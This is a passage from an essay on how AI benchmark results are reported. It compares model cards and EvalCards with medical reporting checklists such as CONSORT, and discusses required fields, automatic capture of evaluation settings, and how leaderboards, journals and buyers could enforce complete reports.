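| Prompt | Eight examples with reasoning | The text and order of the examples, and the formatting around them |
| Sampling | Nothing | Temperature and number of runs |
| Limits | Nothing | Maximum length of an answer |
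| Scoring | "Exact match" | The rule for finding the final answer in the text |
| Software | Nothing in the row | The harness and its version |

The scoring rule is easy to overlook. If one scoring program marks "$18.00" correct when the answer is "18" and another doesn't, and this affects 2% of the questions, the model's score will differ by two percentage points.

OLMo 2's developers publish their evaluation code, so a researcher can probably recover most of these details with some effort. A footnote in the card linking to a specific version of that code would therefore give readers much more information without making the card longer. The developer of a closed model may not publish such code, in which case readers have only the row.

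A fair comparison requires even more. Suppose a rival model's card reports 87.0 on GSM8K with no worked examples. If both developers used all 1,319 questions, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.6 points, so the rival's 1.9-point lead could easily be due to chance. The different prompts could also have produced it. To settle the matter, someone would have to run both models with the same prompt and publish an interval for the difference.

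The other two sample cards, for Qwen3-4B-Base and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, show that cards in the same format can still report different tests. No benchmark appears on all three cards. The OLMo card has MMLU, the Qwen card MMLU-Redux and the Gemini card MMLU-Pro, which are three different sets of questions. The OLMo and Qwen cards share only IFEval, a test of following instructions, and they give different metrics for it. The Qwen and Gemini cards share the programming test LiveCodeBench, but only the Qwen card specifies the version. The OLMo and Gemini cards both have MATH, with scores of 32.5 and 89.7, a gap so large that prompting is unlikely to explain it.

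The form did help in other ways. Qwen's release announcement described training on 119 languages but did not make clear which of them the developers had tested. To fill in the languages field, Dhar and colleagues had to look through the benchmarks separately, where they counted 63 languages. The safety field revealed that OLMo's developers had published only an average over six datasets, which could look good despite a poor result on toxicity or bias.

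Some of the card's conventions could mislead readers. When Dhar and colleagues couldn't establish how a developer had prompted a model, they put the score under "alternative prompting". A reader of the Qwen card could therefore assume that its MMLU-Redux score of 77.3 came from a prompt with worked examples, when the prompting is unknown. The entry "N.A" is also ambiguous, because in one cell it means that nobody published the metric and in another it may mean that nobody ran the test.

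The paper describes the card format as preliminary and calls for studies of whether readers can find the test conditions, recognise unsupported claims and work out how to challenge them. Those studies should also measure how long the cards take to write.

### How completely developers fill in model cards

Model cards, the older format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, have been in use long enough to show how developers treat a voluntary template. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined cards on Hugging Face. Most models with many downloads had a card of some kind. About three quarters of the cards had something in the training section, but only about 15% had anything on evaluation, 17% on limitations and 2% on environmental impact. Developers had adopted the format but mostly left out the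 parts that would have exposed the model to criticism or taken extra work.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates nearly all the models people use today, and most repositories on Hugging Face come from individuals and small groups. In an experiment, the researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with poor or no documentation, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with more downloads. If the effect is real, good cards benefit developers, but evidently not enough to make most of them write about evaluation.

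More recent work suggests that the format has fragmented. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found 947 different section headings in documents for five leading models and in 100 Hugging Face cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 headings. A person can cope with this, but a program that looks for a section called "Evaluation" will miss many results.

In the three EvalCards, Dhar and colleagues could identify the metric for all nine of OLMo's capability scores, five of Qwen's 11 and none of Gemini's 13. Three models can't represent the industry, and these are from 2024 and 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis of 32,000 model cards on late-2026 models, which would be the best way to find out whether fewer evaluation sections are now left blank.

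### What CONSORT has achieved in medicine

CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist for reports of randomised clinical trials. One item is allocation concealment, which means preventing the doctor who enrols patients from finding out which treatment the next patient will get. A doctor who knows may steer sicker patients towards one group, which would bias the result. Like a model's temperature setting, the method of concealment takes only a sentence to report, but authors often leave it out.

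*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials published in medical journals?* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials to compare journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that didn't, on 27 measures of completeness. The endorsing journals did better on 25 measures, though only five of these differences were statistically significant at a strict 1% level. Trial reports in endorsing journals were about 1.8 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99% interval roughly 1.3 to 2.6) and about 1.6 times as likely to describe how the random sequence was generated.

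With a ratio of 1.8, most reports can still be incomplete: if 25% of trials in other journals describe allocation concealment, 45% of trials in endorsing journals would. Turner and colleagues also found that reporting remained inadequate overall.

The comparison doesn't prove that endorsement caused the difference. Endorsing journals may have better editors or attract more careful authors, and the reviewers judged many of the underlying studies to be of low or unclear validity. But endorsement often meant only a line in the instructions to authors, so the review provides little evidence about what strict enforcement would do.

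*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and Sena, 2019) studied 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to the journal PLOS ONE. A random half of the authors were asked to complete the ARRIVE checklist, which plays the same role for animal studies as CONSORT does for clinical trials. No paper in either group fully complied with the guidelines. Reporting of how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%, but no other item improved clearly, so authors can evidently complete a checklist without improving most of their reporting.

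Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) tested a more demanding method at BMJ Open, described in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting of randomised trials*. A researcher checked each manuscript against the core CONSORT items and asked the authors for whatever was missing. This produced more complete reports than ordinary peer review. The trial was small, but together with the PLOS ONE result it suggests that having someone check the manuscript matters more than the checklist itself.

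In 2019, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging authors to submit code. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, report that about three quarters of accepted papers then came with code, up from just under half the year before. Sharing code was already becoming more common, so the policy may explain only part of the increase.

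### How far the medical evidence carries over

The medical evidence is most relevant to academic papers on AI, which also pass through editors and reviewers. The same weakness can appear there, as it has in radiology, where journals endorse AI checklists but enforce them unevenly.

Standards are harder to enforce for model reports because companies publish the reports themselves, and no editor can send them back. A company can also endorse a standard without assigning anyone to check that its reports follow it. Endorsement alone might therefore have less effect than in medicine.

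A reporting standard for AI evaluations that worked as well as CONSORT would still leave large gaps. In the later count on the Evaluation Cards website, 24% of results included a temperature or an acceptable substitute. Increasing that share by CONSORT's factor of 1.8 would bring it to 43%. This is only an illustration, because clinical trials and AI evaluations have little else in common.

Reporting is much easier to automate for AI evaluations than for clinical trials. A clinical trial involves hundreds of decisions by people in different hospitals, and somebody has to write them down. In an AI evaluation, the harness (the software that runs the test) already holds the prompt, temperature, output limit and scoring rule, and can copy them into the report. The medical studies did not test automated reporting, so they may underestimate how well reporting standards could work for AI.

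In both medicine and AI, complete reporting is meant to help people make better decisions. Turner and colleagues measured whether authors reported an item, but not whether doctors then made better decisions. An AI evaluation report could likewise fill in every field a standard requires and still leave a buyer unable to tell which model to choose.

### Required fields, partial records and "not available"

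UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that government evaluators in the international network considered report templates an effective way to make results repeatable. Attendees at the network's 2025 meeting in San Diego did not agree on how flexible the templates should be, since evaluations vary so much.

If Evaluation Cards had rejected incomplete records, it would have had to discard nearly all of its data, and nobody could have counted the gaps. But making every field optional for new results encourages people to leave the awkward ones blank, as happened with model cards. It makes sense to accept partial records of old results and require a small set of fields for new ones.

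The required fields could be the few that nearly every rerun needs, such as the model version, prompt and scoring rule. A tester with no value to enter should have to choose between "not recorded", "withheld" and "doesn't apply". This would remove the ambiguity of "N.A" in the sample EvalCards and let readers distinguish a tester who kept poor records from one who is protecting a hazardous test.

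Testers could still game a form like this with useless or false entries, though spot checks would deal with much of that. If a tester had falsified 5% of its entries, checking 60 random entries against the logs would find at least one false entry about 95% of the time. Testers could also choose settings that make their model look better and report them perfectly. A reporting standard can't prevent this, but it gives critics the information they need to object.

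Publicly ranking developers by how completely they report their evaluations would probably encourage more gaming. Reuel and colleagues avoid this by showing each gap without ranking developers, but a developer with many gaps then suffers only if readers notice them.

### Forms or automatic capture

The most common objection to reporting standards is that they take too much time, which is justified for forms that people complete by hand. If a company tests ten versions of a model on 30 benchmarks and the standard has 20 fields for each result, people have to fill in 6,000 entries. At 20 seconds each, this would take more than 30 hours, and with an error rate of 1%, about 60 entries would be wrong.

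A harness could write nearly all of those entries automatically, with no extra work once someone has built the feature. It would also record what the tester actually ran, whereas a person filling in a form a month later might record what they meant to run. However, a harness can log which reasoning-effort setting it sent to a company's server, but not whether the server applied it, as in Epoch AI's test of gpt-oss through OpenRouter.

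Dhar and colleagues suggest that a program could draft some fields from a model's technical documents for the author to review. Gebru and colleagues object to automation because they want authors to think as they write. That objection holds for the parts that require judgement, but not for settings such as temperature, which the harness should fill in. People should write the few paragraphs that explain why a test is relevant to a decision and where its results stop applying, since software can't explain either.

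The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which of its practices evaluators with few resources should put first, so small organisations will still have to choose. France's evaluation institute suggests working out what decision the test will inform and which results would change it, and beginning with light testing, according to the summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This advice applies more to running tests than to reporting them.

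### One standard or several

The number of proposals is becoming a problem. Reuel and colleagues compare their system, Evaluation Cards, with 15 earlier forms, tools and data formats. They argue that reporting is a coordination problem, which another standard "in isolation" won't solve. NIST alone has several projects under way. Besides AI 800-2 and the draft on uplift, it has proposed what ANSI describes as a framework to help organisations design their own tests. It has also begun "zero drafts", early texts meant to feed into international standards, on AI testing and on documenting models and datasets.

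A developer faced with several competing reporting standards could reasonably wait to see which one is widely adopted, or it could pick the least demanding one and advertise that it complies.

Merging the reporting standards for benchmarks, test runs and evaluators into a single form would be a mistake. The origin of GSM8K's questions is a fact about the benchmark, the temperature is a fact about one run, and the evaluator's funding is a fact about the evaluator. A form that covered everything would be very long, and thousands of testers would have to repeat the same description of GSM8K.

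Keeping the documents separate and agreeing on the names and fields they share would be better. A factsheet would then describe GSM8K once, the harness would produce a record of each run, and the model's card would show the score with links to both. If someone found an error in the benchmark's answer key, they would correct one document, and every card that linked to it would lead to the correction. Evaluation Cards already joins descriptions of benchmarks to records of runs in roughly this way. It has trouble matching benchmark names, and a shared list of identifiers would save much of that work.

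Having everyone use the same short required list matters more than exactly what is on it. CONSORT has extensions for different fields of medicine, but they share a core, so an editor doesn't need to learn a new checklist for every kind of trial. AI evaluation could do the same, with extra items for agents, model judges and dangerous-capability tests.

### Who could insist on complete reports

If checking reports matters more than the checklist itself, it is important to know who can refuse an incomplete report. Regulators can, but only for a small number of models and mostly out of public view. Three other groups could refuse incomplete reports of ordinary results.

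Leaderboards are in the best position to enforce reporting standards because developers want to appear on them, all results are submitted in one place, and software can reject a submission within seconds if a field is empty. A strict leaderboard might lose entries to a more lenient one. To reduce that risk, it could list incomplete submissions separately, without a rank. Developers who cared about their rank would then have a reason to report their settings, and readers would still see the unranked scores.

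Journals and conferences have leverage over academic authors because they control publication. They could ask authors for a file from the evaluation harness instead of a self-completed checklist. Reviewers would have less to read, and the PLOS ONE experiment gives little reason to expect much from the checklist.

Large buyers can require complete evaluation records in their contracts. NIST's centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement for USAi, a federal AI service. The government could eventually use the agreement to demand complete records from suppliers, but nothing published so far shows that it includes such a requirement. Smaller customers have less bargaining power, but they could copy a standard clause from a larger customer's contract.

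An experiment could show fairly quickly whether reporting standards work. A leaderboard could randomly assign new submissions to its usual form or to one that required the core settings, then ask an outsider to rerun a sample from each group. If the requirement raised the share of complete submissions from 24% to 43%, about 100 independent submissions in each group would usually be enough to detect the increase. The reruns would show whether the extra details also helped people reproduce scores.
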